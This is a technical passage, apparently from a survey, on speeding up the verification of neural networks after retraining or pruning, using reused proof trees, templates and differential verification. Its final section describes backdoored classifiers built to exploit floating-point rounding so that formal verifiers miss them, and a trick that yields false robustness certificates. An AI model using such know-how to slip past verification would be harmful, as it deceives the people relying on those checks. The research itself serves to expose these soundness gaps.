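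Almost all of Olive's advantage over IVAN came from instances with a counterexample. Engineers using Olive can therefore find out sooner that an update has broken something, which is useful in a cycle of training and checking. Where the specification still held, the two tools took about the same time, as expected if both check every leaf. Olive also settled fewer of the hard problems within the time limit. The paper's figures add up to 105 instances that IVAN settled but on which the fresh search ran out of time, compared with 78 for Olive's greedy version and 85 for its balanced version.

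These averages come from instances that suit reuse. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the size of each input region until the old proof needed a substantial tree, usually of 100 to 500 nodes, because a one-node tree offers nothing to reuse. A typical set of specifications would include many easy ones, as IVAN's tests did. α,β-CROWN was hardly faster than the basic search here, but that is weak evidence of how it performs at its best. It is designed to run on graphics processors, and the team describes a machine with 60 virtual CPUs and mentions no graphics processor.

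A test of heavier pruning on two of the photograph classifiers gave the most useful result for anyone planning to rely on old trees. The figures are again speed-ups over a fresh search.

| Weights pruned | Basic: IVAN | Basic: Olive, balanced | Deep: IVAN | Deep: Olive, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.79 | 2.85 |
| 1% | 1.73 | 2.86 | 1.78 | 3.40 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 2.71 | 1.84 | 2.85 |
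| 7% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Up to 3%, the benefit hardly changes. At 7%, reusing the old tree takes 8 to 14 times as long as starting again, and at 12% it takes 33 to 50 times as long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the old tree is no longer a useful guide once the networks differ this much. It isn't obvious that this alone would make reuse 50 times slower. Heavy pruning may have made many of the problems so easy that a fresh search needed only a call or two, while the tools that started from old trees still had 50 to 250 leaves to work through, but they don't test this.

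Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether reuse will speed up or slow down the search after a given update. The digit classifiers still gained from reuse with 12% of their weights pruned, so the percentage pruned isn't enough to predict the result. Zhang and colleagues leave the question to future work and suggest that for now it may take an expert's judgement. A cruder precaution is to run a fresh search alongside the reused one, with half the machines each, and stop when either finishes. This takes at most about twice as long as giving all the machines to the faster search, which is a small delay compared with a fiftyfold slowdown. But it would also cancel most of an average 2.4-fold speedup.

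### Why old conclusions don't carry over

IVAN and Olive reuse the cases from the old proof, but the analyser must check each one again. Reusing the old results would save more work, and this is sometimes possible when the network hasn't changed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by recording conflicts. A conflict is a combination of neuron states, such as "r1 inactive and r4 active", that the verifier has shown to be impossible for any input that violates the specification. Later searches on the same network can skip every case that contains it.

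Reusing the verifier's earlier finding that a state is impossible is sound when the later question is narrower than the earlier one, meaning that its input region and its set of forbidden outputs both lie inside the earlier ones. Any input that satisfied the narrower question in that state would also satisfy the wider question there, which the verifier has already ruled out.

The argument depends on the weights staying the same. In the earlier example, the network has h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and y = h1 + h2, for x between −1 and 1, and the specification says y ≤ 1.5. When h2 is inactive, y equals x and can't exceed 1, so the verifier records "h2 inactive" as a conflict. The conflict remains valid if the next query covers only x from 0 to 1. But suppose an update changes the first neuron to h1 = ReLU(1.6x). At x = 1, h2 is inactive and y is 1.6, which violates the specification. A verifier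 that reused the old conflict would skip the case containing this counterexample and wrongly report that the specification holds.

An engineer could have the analyser check each old conflict on the new weights before using it. That takes one call per conflict, much as IVAN makes one call per leaf, so reusing conflicts no longer saves work. Ugare and colleagues tried the warm start in Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial optimisation program, which begins from an earlier solution, and found no significant speed-up on updated networks.

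Reusing conflicts can still save time within each version, because owners often ask many related questions about one network. For example, they may ask how large a disturbance an image can take before its label changes, which a verifier determines by trying one size after another. For a digit classifier, reusing conflicts from the larger sizes cut the average time per image from 316 seconds to 234, a factor of 1.35, and raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

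The best result, a 1.92-fold speedup, came from a project that trains one network to help prove that another can safely steer a docking spacecraft. Training alternates with verification, and each counterexample is added to the training data. When a query was too hard, the verifier split the input region in half and reused the conflicts in both halves. The average time over 491 queries fell from 84 seconds to 44. Each round of training changes the weights, so conflicts from the previous round no longer apply.

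The gain also depends on how many conflicts a search produces. In a third test, which looked for the pixels that determine how a network classifies a traffic sign, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses IVAN's approach similarly on a fixed network, starting successive queries from the leaves of earlier search trees.

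### What a constant factor is worth

All these methods speed up the search by a constant factor, usually between 1.3 and 4. A constant factor helps very little when the worst-case search time grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. If each additional unstable neuron doubled the search time, a verifier 2.4 times as fast could handle log₂ 2.4 ≈ 1.3 more neurons in the same time. A verifier 3.8 times as fast could handle 1.9 more, and the best case, a speedup of 43 times, would allow 5.4 more.

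Practical verifiers usually do better than the worst case, so the same speedup lets them handle more extra neurons in the same time. If the work doubled with every 50 additional neurons, a 2.4-fold speedup would make room for about 63 more. That helps a little with a network of a few thousand neurons, but it doesn't make it feasible to verify a language model. No network in the IVAN or Olive tests had as many as 10,000 neurons.

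The same limit applies to specifications on which the verifier ran out of time before the update. The next search can start from the unfinished tree, but repeating this over many updates gives only a limited gain. Suppose the time limit allows L calls, so that a fresh search reaches a tree of L nodes. By the cost formula, a search that starts from that tree after the next update reaches about 1.5L nodes, and the one after that reaches about 1.75L. The tree never grows past 2L nodes, because at that size rechecking the leaves uses all L calls. If a specification needs a tree of 10L nodes, the search cannot finish unless pruning or better splits shrink the tree.

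The speedup matters more than these sums suggest for a network that its owner can already verify. The network stays the same size from one update to the next, so the exponential term doesn't grow, but the owner must repeat the check each time. A check that took ten hours after every weekly update would take a little over four, if the saving lasts through a long series of updates. The published tests don't show that it does, since each measured a single step from an original network to an altered one. Reuse without pruning can only add splits to a tree, so a tree reused for a year might accumulate many that no longer help.

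## Reusing intermediate results in later checks

A verifier that starts from an old specification tree must still run the analyser through the whole network for every case. Another way to save work is to store a result from the middle of the network, so that later checks can stop when they reach it. Researchers call this stored result a template.

### How a template works

A template at layer k is a box with one interval for each neuron in that layer. The analyser has already proved that any values inside the box lead to an output that meets the specification. For a later check, the verifier runs the analyser through only the first k layers to get a box containing every value the new inputs can produce at layer k. If this box lies inside the template, the specification holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. This containment is called subsumption, or a match. If any part of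 the box lies outside the template, the analyser continues to the output.

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs and a first layer that computes

- x₃ = 5x₁ + 5x₂
- x₄ = 5x₁ − 5x₂

The template allows x₃ to range from 0.5 to 3.5 and x₄ from −2 to 1. Three input regions need checking:

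| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.5 to 2.5 | −2 to −1 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 1 to 2 | −1 to 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.3 | 2.25 to 2.75 | −0.5 to 0 |

All three fit inside the template, so one proof about the later layers settles all three checks.

Making a template takes several attempts, because the verifier has to find a box that is large enough to be useful but still provable. The effort is worthwhile only if many checks share the template. That happens when an attacker could change any small patch of an image. A 2 × 2 patch fits in 729 positions on an MNIST digit, and each position is a separate check. The values produced by different disturbances of one image tend to become more similar deeper in the network, so a single template can cover many of them.

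Templates, like the conflicts that Elsaleh and colleagues record, were first used to answer many questions about one unchanged network. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues introduced them in *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021), later published as *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*. Their method made verification 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast on fully connected networks. In a network with convolutional layers, it could place templates only after the last of those layers, so it could skip less work.

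### What has to be proved again after an update

A proof that uses a template shows that the early layers map the given inputs into the template, and that every value in the template is safe when passed through the later layers. An update invalidates whichever of these facts depends on the changed weights.

| Layers that changed | Prove each template again? | Run each input region through the early layers again? |
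|---|---|---|
| Only those after layer k | Yes | No, if the verifier stored the old boxes |
| Only those up to layer k | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a seven-layer network has 729 checks and four templates at layer 2, and 80% of the checks match a template. A fresh verification analyses 729 × 7 = 5,103 layers. If the update changes only the later layers and the templates are still provable, the verifier analyses 4 × 5 = 20 layers to re-prove the templates and 146 × 5 = 730 for the checks that match none, which is about a seventh of a fresh verification's work. If every layer has changed, it also has to analyse the first two layers for all 729 checks, which raises the total to 2,208 layers, or 43% of a fresh verification's work. If a template is no longer provable, the verifier has to continue every check that relied on it alone through to the output.

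The same calculation shows why templates don't help with the most common robustness specification, in which every pixel may change slightly and each image has only one input region. When the whole network has changed, re-proving the template takes L − k layers and running the region up to it takes k. The total is L layers, the same as a fresh check.

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic's tool, FANC, applies templates to rounded and pruned networks. It re-proves every template and runs every region through the early layers again, so it cannot give a false guarantee. Before these checks, it adjusts the templates to fit the updated network. Suppose an update changes the second neuron in the example to x₄ = 5x₁ − 6x₂. The first region now gives x₄ from −2.4 to −1.3, which is partly outside the template. FANC runs the original image through the new early layers, which takes almost no time because it involves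 a single point and no analyser. It then stretches the template to include a small neighbourhood of the result. The image gives x₄ = −1.85, so including 0.55 on either side of that value is enough. In tests, adjusting the templates raised the speedup from 1.26 to 1.5. Between 28% and 85% of the stretched templates could still be proved on the rounded networks.

FANC's median speedup was 1.55 for rounded networks, with a best result of 4.1. These figures leave out the time spent making templates. When Ugare and colleagues included it and timed the verification of an original network plus one rounded version, the speedups ranged from 0.99 to 2.35. For pruned networks the median was 1.48, but the benefit lasted longer in some networks than in others:

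| Weights pruned | Digits, fully connected | Digits, convolutional | Photographs, fully connected | Photographs, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.72 | 1.49 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 2.77 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| 70% | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |

In the convolutional networks, the team pruned only the fully connected layers.

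At worst, FANC was 3% slower than verifying from scratch, a much smaller slowdown than the worst ones from old specification trees. The comparison isn't direct, because the tests used different networks and FANC works with an incomplete verifier that never splits cases. But a useless template does slow verification less than an unhelpful tree, because it adds only the time needed to re-prove it and compare it with each box.

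An engineer can also quickly predict whether FANC will help by running ordinary images through both networks and recording the largest relative difference between their values at any layer. For the fully connected digit classifier, the speedup fell from 2.78 to 1.09 as this difference rose from 0.10 to 0.16. The convolutional digit classifier still had a speedup of 1.48 at 0.16, so the engineer would have to find out separately for each network how large the difference can be before FANC stops helping.

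### How many checks have to match

Das and colleagues give a formula for the speedup from using templates on one network:

S = 1 / (1 + h − ρ · (L − k)/L)

Here ρ is the share of checks that match a template, and (L − k)/L is the share of the network that each match skips. The overhead h is the extra work per check, as a fraction of the cost of a full check:

h = λ · m/r + η · m/(L · ν)

The first term is the time needed to make m templates divided by r, the number of checks that share them, where λ is the time to make one template, measured in full checks. The second is the time needed to compare a box with the templates, where η is the time per comparison and ν is the analyser's time per layer. If four templates each take as long to make as ten full checks, and 729 checks share them, the first term is 40/729, or about 0.055.

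Take seven layers, templates at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.1. If 80% of checks match,

S = 1 / (1 + 0.1 − 0.8 × 5/7) = 1 / 0.529 ≈ 1.89

If only 10% match,

S = 1 / (1 + 0.1 − 0.1 × 5/7) = 1 / 1.029 ≈ 0.97

which is a slowdown of about 3%. The break-even match rate is 0.1 × 7/5 = 14%. Even if every check matched and templates cost nothing, the speedup could not exceed 7/2 = 3.5, because each check still has to get through the first two layers.

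Moving the template deeper usually raises the match rate but leaves less work to skip. At layer 5, with the same overhead, a perfect match rate gives a speedup of only 1.23. The formula assumes that every layer takes the same time, which is a poor approximation for networks that mix convolutional and fully connected layers.

### Why some networks have few matches

A template has to be at least as wide as every box it covers, so any neuron that is unstable in one of those boxes is unstable in the template too. The more unstable neurons a template has, the harder it is to prove safe.

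A template covering many checks is easier to prove safe when the checks share their unstable neurons. For example, 1,000 checks on a layer of 200 neurons might each have 20 unstable neurons. If they are always the same 20, the template has to treat only those 20 as unstable. If each check has a different random 20, almost every neuron is unstable in some check, so the template has to treat about 200 as unstable, and the analyser is unlikely to prove it safe. Using many narrower templates doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier has to make each one and compare boxes with it.

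Das and colleagues measure this by the fraction of jointly stable neurons in a layer, meaning those that are stable in at least a share p of the checks. In the first case above, the fraction is 90% for every p. In the second, it is close to 100% at p = 0.8 and close to zero at p = 1. A steep drop as p rises means different neurons are unstable in different checks, so a template that covers more checks must account for many more unstable neurons.

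They measured joint stability and match rates on 12 networks, each with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons. Six classified MNIST digits and six classified CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset, one network was trained normally and another with PGD, which trains on the most damaging disturbed images an attack can find. The other four were trained with methods designed to make networks easier to certify (SABR, TAPS, CURE and CPD). The checks covered random changes to between 1 and 30 pixels, 2 × 2 patches and, for the digits, small changes in rotation, contrast and brightness.

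Match rates were very low at the first layer and rose in later ones. They were generally higher for the four networks trained for certification than for those with standard or PGD training, which had low match rates at every layer on the photographs. The rates were hard to predict even among networks trained for certification. At layer 2 on the digits, for example, about 80% of checks matched with TAPS and fewer than 60% with CPD.

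Templates usually failed when joint stability was low, but high joint stability did not guarantee that they would work. The early layers of the standard and PGD photograph networks had many jointly stable neurons but few matches. A neuron can be stable in every check even if its interval varies too much for one template to contain it.

### Choosing templates automatically

Because match rates vary so much, Das and colleagues built a tool called FastCert that tests templates before relying on them. For each image, it tries one, two and four templates at each candidate layer, runs 200 sample checks, and compares the match rate with the break-even rate from the formula. It keeps only the layers that pass, and if none do, it verifies without templates.

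The team tested FastCert on verifying networks against changes to any three pixels. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, so the team used two existing tools that verify larger sets. A proof for a set of, say, 50 pixels covers every set of three within it. The team ran up to 75,000 checks on each of ten images per network, and compared FastCert with the earlier policy of always placing one template at layers 2 and 3. The table shows some of the speedups over verification without templates, using one of the two tools.

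| Network | Matches, fixed policy | Matches, FastCert | Speedup, fixed policy | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large CPD | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Digits, standard | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Digits, PGD | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Photographs, CURE | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Photographs, standard | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

FastCert was faster than the fixed policy in 46 of 48 configurations, with an average gain of 1.13 times. Where templates were useless, it cut the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. On the PGD digit network, nearly 89% of checks matched, but the speedup was only 1.17 times, probably because most of the matches came in late layers.

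These results come from repeated checks of one network, and FastCert doesn't reuse its templates on an updated network. For an owner who retrains often, it would modestly reduce the computation needed to verify each version.

### Storing a box for every layer

If an update changes only part of a network, a verifier can save more work by storing bounds at every layer. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) start from a proof made of a chain of sets S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ. Each layer maps every value in one set into the next, and the last set contains only safe outputs. Ordinary networks have no interfaces between layers, so these sets, which Cheng and Yan call state abstractions, fill that role.

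After an update, the verifier checks whether each changed layer still maps its old input set into its old output set. If every changed layer does, the specification holds for the new network. Unchanged layers need no new check, and the checks on changed layers can run in parallel because none depends on another's result. If a layer fails, the verifier enlarges that layer's output set and propagates the larger set through the later layers until the result fits inside one of the old sets. If it never fits, the verifier may have to re-verify the whole network.

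Splitting the proof this way also makes each check small enough for a more precise method. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the inputs originally range from −1 to 1, and interval arithmetic bounds a neuron in the second layer by 12. Extending the inputs to 1.1 raises the bound to 12.4, which is outside the stored set. An exact solver applied to just the first two layers finds that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

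They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera. They froze the convolutional layers and verified only the layers after them, because verifiers at the time couldn't handle the whole network. They then fine-tuned the network repeatedly, each time starting from the previous version. Re-verification took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original time in the four cases. Those figures count only the slower of two parts that ran in parallel, so the total computation could be up to twice as much. When the network stayed the same and only the range of inputs grew, re-verification took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the original time.

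The savings are much larger than FANC's, but the conditions were favourable. The specification held after every update, the fine-tuning was light, and the proof did not cover the frozen layers. With heavier retraining, more layers would produce values outside their old sets.

### Updates to the last layer

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, tested a longer series of updates, verifying after each of 100 consecutive steps. Their main network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and predicted a person's movements for a robot working nearby. The specification required the predicted speeds and accelerations to stay within reasonable limits.

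Their verifier divides the input region into up to 250 smaller regions, called branches, and computes bounds for each. With branch management, it keeps the old division after an update and recomputes only the bounds, much as IVAN starts from old leaves. If the bounds become too loose, it divides the region again. When training changed every layer, branch management cut the average time per step from 11.6 seconds to 3.9.

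If training changes only the last layer, the verifier can also store each branch's bounds at the second-to-last layer and start later checks from them. Wei and Liu call this incremental computation.

| Method, last layer changing | Average time (s) | Share of inputs verified |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 11.40 | 94.38% |
| Branch management | 3.94 | 93.69% |
| Branch management and incremental computation | 0.47 | 93.69% |

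Together, the two methods were 24 times as fast as verifying from scratch. Adding interval networks, which cover a range of weights in advance, reduced the time to 0.12 seconds.

Over the 100 steps, with every layer changing, the share of inputs verified using the old division fell only from 93.70% to 93.67%. It helped that each step changed the weights very little. The branches also divide the inputs rather than the states of neurons, so they still apply when the neurons behave differently. They could serve as a first guess after retraining from a new random start, though the new network might need finer cuts in different places.

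About 6% of the inputs remained unverified even without reuse, so the method made an incomplete guarantee faster to renew. An owner who needs a proof for every input would have to further divide the remaining regions, where the analyser's bounds are loosest.

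## Proving that the new network stays close to the old one

An owner can prove that the new network's outputs stay within a small distance of the old one's. The old guarantee then carries over wherever it held by a wide enough margin. In those cases, the owner doesn't have to prove the original specification again for the new network, as they would when starting from old trees or templates.

Suppose that throughout an input region the old classifier scored the correct class at least 0.8 above every other class. If an update moves no score by more than 0.3, then at worst the correct score falls by 0.3 and a rival's rises by 0.3, so the correct class still leads by at least 0.2. If scores may move by 0.5, the lead could become −0.2, and nothing follows. In general, if the old lead was at least m and no score moves by more than ε, then

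new lead ≥ m − 2ε

The number m has to be the smallest lead in the region, not the lead on one image, so the owner needs to have stored it with the old proof. If ε is too large, the specification may still hold, but the owner has to prove it some other way. Bounding the change in the lead directly can help, because the lead doesn't change when all the scores rise by the same amount.

A single bound on ε renews the guarantee for every specification whose input region lies inside the tested region and whose old margin was large enough.

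### Tracking the difference layer by layer

An analyser could bound the difference between two networks by bounding each network's outputs separately and subtracting. Suppose f(x) = 2x and f′(x) = 2.1x, with x from −1 to 1. The separate bounds are −2 to 2 and −2.1 to 2.1, and subtracting them gives −4.1 to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which is never larger than 0.1 in size. The subtracted bounds are much looser because they include cases where the two networks receive different inputs.

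Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, use this example to motivate differential verification. Their tool runs both networks on one symbolic input, which stands for every input in the region, and bounds the difference at each pair of corresponding neurons. If h and h′ are the values leaving a layer in the old and new networks, and W and W′ are the next layer's weights, the difference entering that layer is

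W′h′ − Wh = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h

plus any change in the constants. The term W′(h′ − h) carries forward the difference so far, and (W′ − W)h adds the effect of this layer's weight changes. ReLU can shrink a difference but never enlarge it or reverse its sign.

In the absolute-value network, an update changed h1 = ReLU(x) to ReLU(1.1x). The interval bounds on the old and new outputs are 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.1, and subtracting them shows only that the outputs differ by at most 2.1. Tracking the difference through the network gives a tighter bound without case splits. The first neuron's value differs by at most 0.1 both before and after ReLU, and the other neuron's doesn't change, so the output changes by at most 0.1. The old proof showed that y ≤ 1, so the new network has y ≤ 1.1, which is within the limit of 1.5.

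Paulsen and colleagues also compared a network with an exact copy of itself. ReluDiff proved in under a second that the difference was smaller than any chosen ε. ReluVal, an ordinary verifier, was given both copies as one combined network and timed out after several hours.

The main tests of ReluDiff compared 49 networks with copies whose weights had been truncated from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 closeness properties, while no other tool proved more than 413. When its bounds are too loose, ReluDiff divides the input region and tries again. For one property of the ACAS Xu networks, it needed about 66,000 subregions, while ReluVal needed more than 66 million. But on the largest digit classifier, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties in which every pixel could change by 3 grey levels out of 255.

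ReluDiff loses precision at unstable neurons, where it often replaces a formula in the inputs with a fixed interval. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, use sloping bounds that keep some of the formula. They also give some unstable neurons a symbol of their own, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. For a small network whose weights they rounded to whole numbers, the bounds on the difference were:

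| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate results | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff | −1.65 | 1.18 |

Tighter bounds let more guarantees transfer. On the largest digit classifier, when every pixel could change by up to 8 grey levels, one pass of an improved ReluDiff gave an average ε of 3.80, and one pass of NeuroDiff gave 1.30. If those bounds held for every score, a guarantee would transfer only where the old network's top score led the next by more than 7.6 with ReluDiff or 2.6 with NeuroDiff, on scores that typically run from −10 to 10. ReluDiff's tests bounded the change in only the target label's score, so transferring a classification guarantee would require further checks on the other labels.

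### Which kinds of closeness are easier to prove

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, track the difference with zonotopes. A zonotope writes each neuron's value as

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

where c and the g's are known numbers and each e is an unknown between −1 and 1. Neurons share the same unknowns, so errors from one source can cancel when later layers combine them. The value always lies within |g₁| + … + |gₙ| of c.

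The tool VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network and one for the difference between them. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. At each ReLU, the two corresponding neurons can each be active, inactive or unstable, which makes nine combinations. In six of them, VeryDiff can compute the new difference from the zonotopes it already has. In the other three, it adds a new unknown to cover the error. For two identical networks, the bound stays at exactly zero, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows on a small example.

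The team compared VeryDiff with other tools on networks before and after pruning, which in some cases was followed by further training. Each speedup is a median over the problems that both tools solved.

| What the tools had to prove | Proofs, VeryDiff | Proofs, other tool | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs within ε, ACAS Xu | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) | 15 |
| Outputs within ε, digits | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) | 517 |
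| NeuroDiff's version of the property, ACAS Xu | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) | 43 |
| NeuroDiff's version of the property, digits | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) | 4.5 |
| Same label where the old network is confident, particle jets | 77 | 18 (α,β-CROWN) | 325 |

Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time there refining bounds. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on the digits, 110 compared with 62.

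The owner of a classifier usually cares more about labels than scores. Two networks are Top-1 equivalent on a region if they choose the same label for every input in it. Tracking the difference did not help to prove Top-1 equivalence and even slowed the search. The margin formula suggests that this is because a region may contain inputs where the old network's two highest scores almost tie, and even a tiny ε can't guarantee the same label there. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification in general, whatever kind of bounds a tool uses. Top-1 equivalence is usually false on large regions anyway, since pruning nearly always changes some labels.

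They therefore propose a weaker property. The new network has to choose the same label only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. Classifiers compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A confidence of at least δ implies a lead of at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At 90% confidence, the top score leads the next by at least 2.20, so the label won't change if no score moves by more than 1.09. At 99%, the lead is at least 4.60, and each score can move by up to 2.29 without changing the label.

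This property can hold over much larger regions than small neighbourhoods of chosen images. The tests used networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, with input ranges measured in standard deviations. At δ = 0.99, tracking the difference between the two networks made some proofs up to 677 times as fast as in the same tool without it. But the property can cover few inputs when the confidence threshold is high. For three networks, both VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN could prove the property only at a confidence of 99.99999%.

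The next gain in precision may come from splitting cases differently. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits on whether the difference between paired neurons is positive or negative, whereas earlier tools split on the state of a single neuron. The tool compares two inputs to one network, but the same split might work for two versions of a network.

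### Closeness for most inputs

A proof of closeness fails if the two networks' outputs differ too much on even one input in the region. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes this requirement for compressed networks by requiring the outputs to stay within ε of each other for at least a share γ of the inputs, such as 99.99%.

SimCert first tracks the difference through the layers to get a lower and an upper bound, each a linear formula in the inputs. It then estimates how often a random input keeps both bounds within ε. Earlier work on probabilistic robustness used Hoeffding's inequality, which takes account of a quantity's range but not of how much it usually varies. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which includes the variance σ². The probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by t or more is at most

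exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

where M is the largest possible distance from the mean. Compression errors tend to have low variance, so this usually gives a stronger guarantee.

In the paper's example, x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the difference between the networks' outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε, the largest difference allowed, is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees closeness for at least 13.9% of values of x, and Bernstein's for at least 23.6%. Both are very cautious here, because a direct calculation guarantees at least 77.8%: the upper formula never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.56. The inequalities are useful when there are hundreds of input variables, which make the direct calculation much harder.

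Pruning can remove whole neurons, which leaves the two networks with layers of different sizes. SimCert fills each gap with a neuron that always outputs zero, so that the neurons in the two networks can be paired again. Li and colleagues say earlier differential verifiers could not handle this mismatch, though Paulsen and Wang had already noted that setting all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero has the same effect as removing it.

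The largest test used a pruned photograph classifier with 10,240 hidden neurons and let 30 random pixels vary. A guarantee covering 99.99% of inputs let the pixels vary over a range 9% to 20% wider than NeuroDiff's guarantee, which covers all inputs. With 15% pruning and ε = 0.12, for example, the range was 0.439, compared with 0.368 for NeuroDiff, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

That is a modest gain for giving up full coverage. The calculation also assumes that pixels vary independently, which they don't in real photographs. An attacker can search for the remaining 0.01% of inputs, so this kind of guarantee suits random noise better than deliberate attacks.

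### Faults, corrections and long series of updates

A new network that stays close to the old one keeps its mistakes as well as its correct behaviour. If the old network scored a wrong class 0.8 higher than any other, and no score moved by more than 0.3, the new network will make the same mistake. Correcting it would require some score to move by at least 0.4.

An update meant to change behaviour therefore has to make the two networks differ somewhere, and the owner has to specify where. Engineers can prove closeness outside the region they meant to change and verify the new behaviour inside it against its own specification. They also need a buffer between the two regions, because a ReLU network's outputs cannot jump at a boundary. This is practical for ACAS Xu, whose five inputs are distances, angles and speeds. It is much harder for a photograph classifier, since nobody can write "cyclists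 at dusk" as a set of pixel ranges.

Retraining from a new random start leaves no correspondence between the old and new neurons, so their differences can't be tracked pair by pair. Even swapping the two hidden neurons in the absolute-value network, which doesn't change its function, widens the interval bound on the output difference from exactly zero to the range −2 to 2. That is no better than bounding each network separately and subtracting the results. Teuber and colleagues also warn that speedups may shrink as the two networks' weights move further apart.

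Small updates can use up the margin too. If each one can lower the top score by 0.05 and raise the runner-up by 0.05, a lead of 0.8 could be gone after eight updates. The owner can avoid adding up these worst cases by comparing each version directly with the last fully verified one. But if the network keeps drifting, that comparison will eventually fail, and the owner will need a fresh proof with new margins.

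It isn't clear how often proving closeness takes less computation than verifying the new network directly, because the experiments only compare tools that try to prove closeness with each other. VeryDiff has to track two networks and their difference through every layer, so direct verification may well be faster for one simple specification. Proving closeness is more attractive when the old proof took a lot of computation, when one bound is enough to show that many specifications still hold, or when the only specification anyone can write is that the new network should behave like the old one.

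### Deployment as an unannounced update

Moving a network from the verifier to a product can change what it computes, even if its weights stay the same. Most verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but devices use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. With 32-bit numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, while with 64-bit numbers it comes to 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 1 in both formats. The processor, the software library and the batch size can all affect the order in which a device adds numbers.

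Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the idealised network, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs a deployed network can actually produce. To show the gap, they added neurons to a digit classifier that compute sums like the ones above. The result depends on the device's arithmetic, and a particular result makes the network give wrong labels. One version was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit numbers. Another responded to the order of addition, with these accuracies:

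| Software and processor | One image at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The team ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the altered networks. All ten configurations caught the backdoor in the table but missed the one triggered by precision. They also missed the hardest of the three order-based backdoors, though it never activated in the eight environments tested. Running the verifiers in exact arithmetic would not help, because they would still be verifying the idealised network.

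Szász and colleagues suggest that a practically sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the device. If the device always adds in the same order, interval bounds that follow that order and its rounding rules are sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst order, a problem they suspect is NP-hard.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in ordinary networks, whereas the earlier work used networks sabotaged on purpose. The certifier Murray tested uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much a lead can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies an image against changes of size r if the lead exceeds L · r. For three normally trained classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at sizes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to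 matter. A search at the usual sizes found none among the test images.

Murray then added a large constant to one layer of each network and cancelled its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. At least 370 of the photograph classifier's certificates, or 7.9%, were also false.

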